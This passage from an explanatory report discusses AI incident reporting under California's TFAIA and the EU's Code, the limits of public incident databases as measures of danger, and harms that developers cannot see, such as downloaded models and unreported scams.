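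Both systems depend on the developer discovering the incident. California's 15-day reporting period starts at that point, so a company that monitors poorly will have less to report. Members of the public can also send confidential reports through a state portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. This helps when a victim or employee notices an incident before the company does, although few victims could judge whether their case meets the legal definition.

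A company may also hesitate to report if it expects a lawsuit. Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether that will hold in practice. In California, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, so one penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Lawsuits and bad publicity could cost much more, so a developer might be tempted to hide an incident.

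California exempts the reports from its public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents without naming the companies. This confidentiality may make developers more candid, but customers won't learn from the summary which model to avoid.

### Counting incidents in public

Outsiders can use public incident databases as a partial alternative. The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a set of draft guidelines on reporting, names the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. That monitor draws mainly on news reports, while the independent AI Incident Database also accepts submissions from the public.

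Incident databases can show that a type of harm has happened, and how. This is useful to a developer writing a threat model, and the EU's Code lists these databases among the sources that developers can use to analyse a risk. They can also show that two companies have had the same kind of accident, which neither company might learn from its own records.

The number of entries in an incident database is a poor measure of how dangerous AI is. Suppose that 1,000 incidents happen every year, and that journalists report 5% of them one year and 10% the next. The database would grow by 50 entries in the first year and 100 in the second, although the danger had not changed. Similarly, the count could fall only because newspapers had lost interest. The count can also double while the danger per user falls, if four times as many people use the systems. It also depends on whether curators treat a thousand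 complaints about one faulty product as one incident or a thousand.

### What stays invisible

Once someone has downloaded a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer can't see their conversations, close their account or recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. The EU's Code suggests watching software collections, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use a model, but this finds only users who leave public traces. If anyone can download a model, tests before release are therefore the last chance to find a danger while the developer can still withhold the model.

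Careful attackers have a reason to choose models they can run themselves. OpenAI notes that a Chinese strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models of this kind, but the company couldn't determine why the two groups it banned had used ChatGPT instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Each developer may then see only a part that looks harmless, and nobody may see the whole operation unless the companies share what they know.

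A developer also can't see what happens outside its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia. The company could examine how the scammers used ChatGPT, but those records alone couldn't show how much each man paid or how the loss affected him. Harms to society are even harder to see, because conversation logs don't record, for example, a firm's decision not to hire a graduate.

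Other cases stay hidden because nobody reports them. A patient who gets worse after following a chatbot's advice may blame the illness, and a scam victim may be too ashamed to tell anyone. Researchers could find some of these cases without waiting for complaints, for example by having hospitals ask every patient who suddenly stopped taking a medicine whether a chatbot had advised it. This would also uncover cases involving downloaded models.
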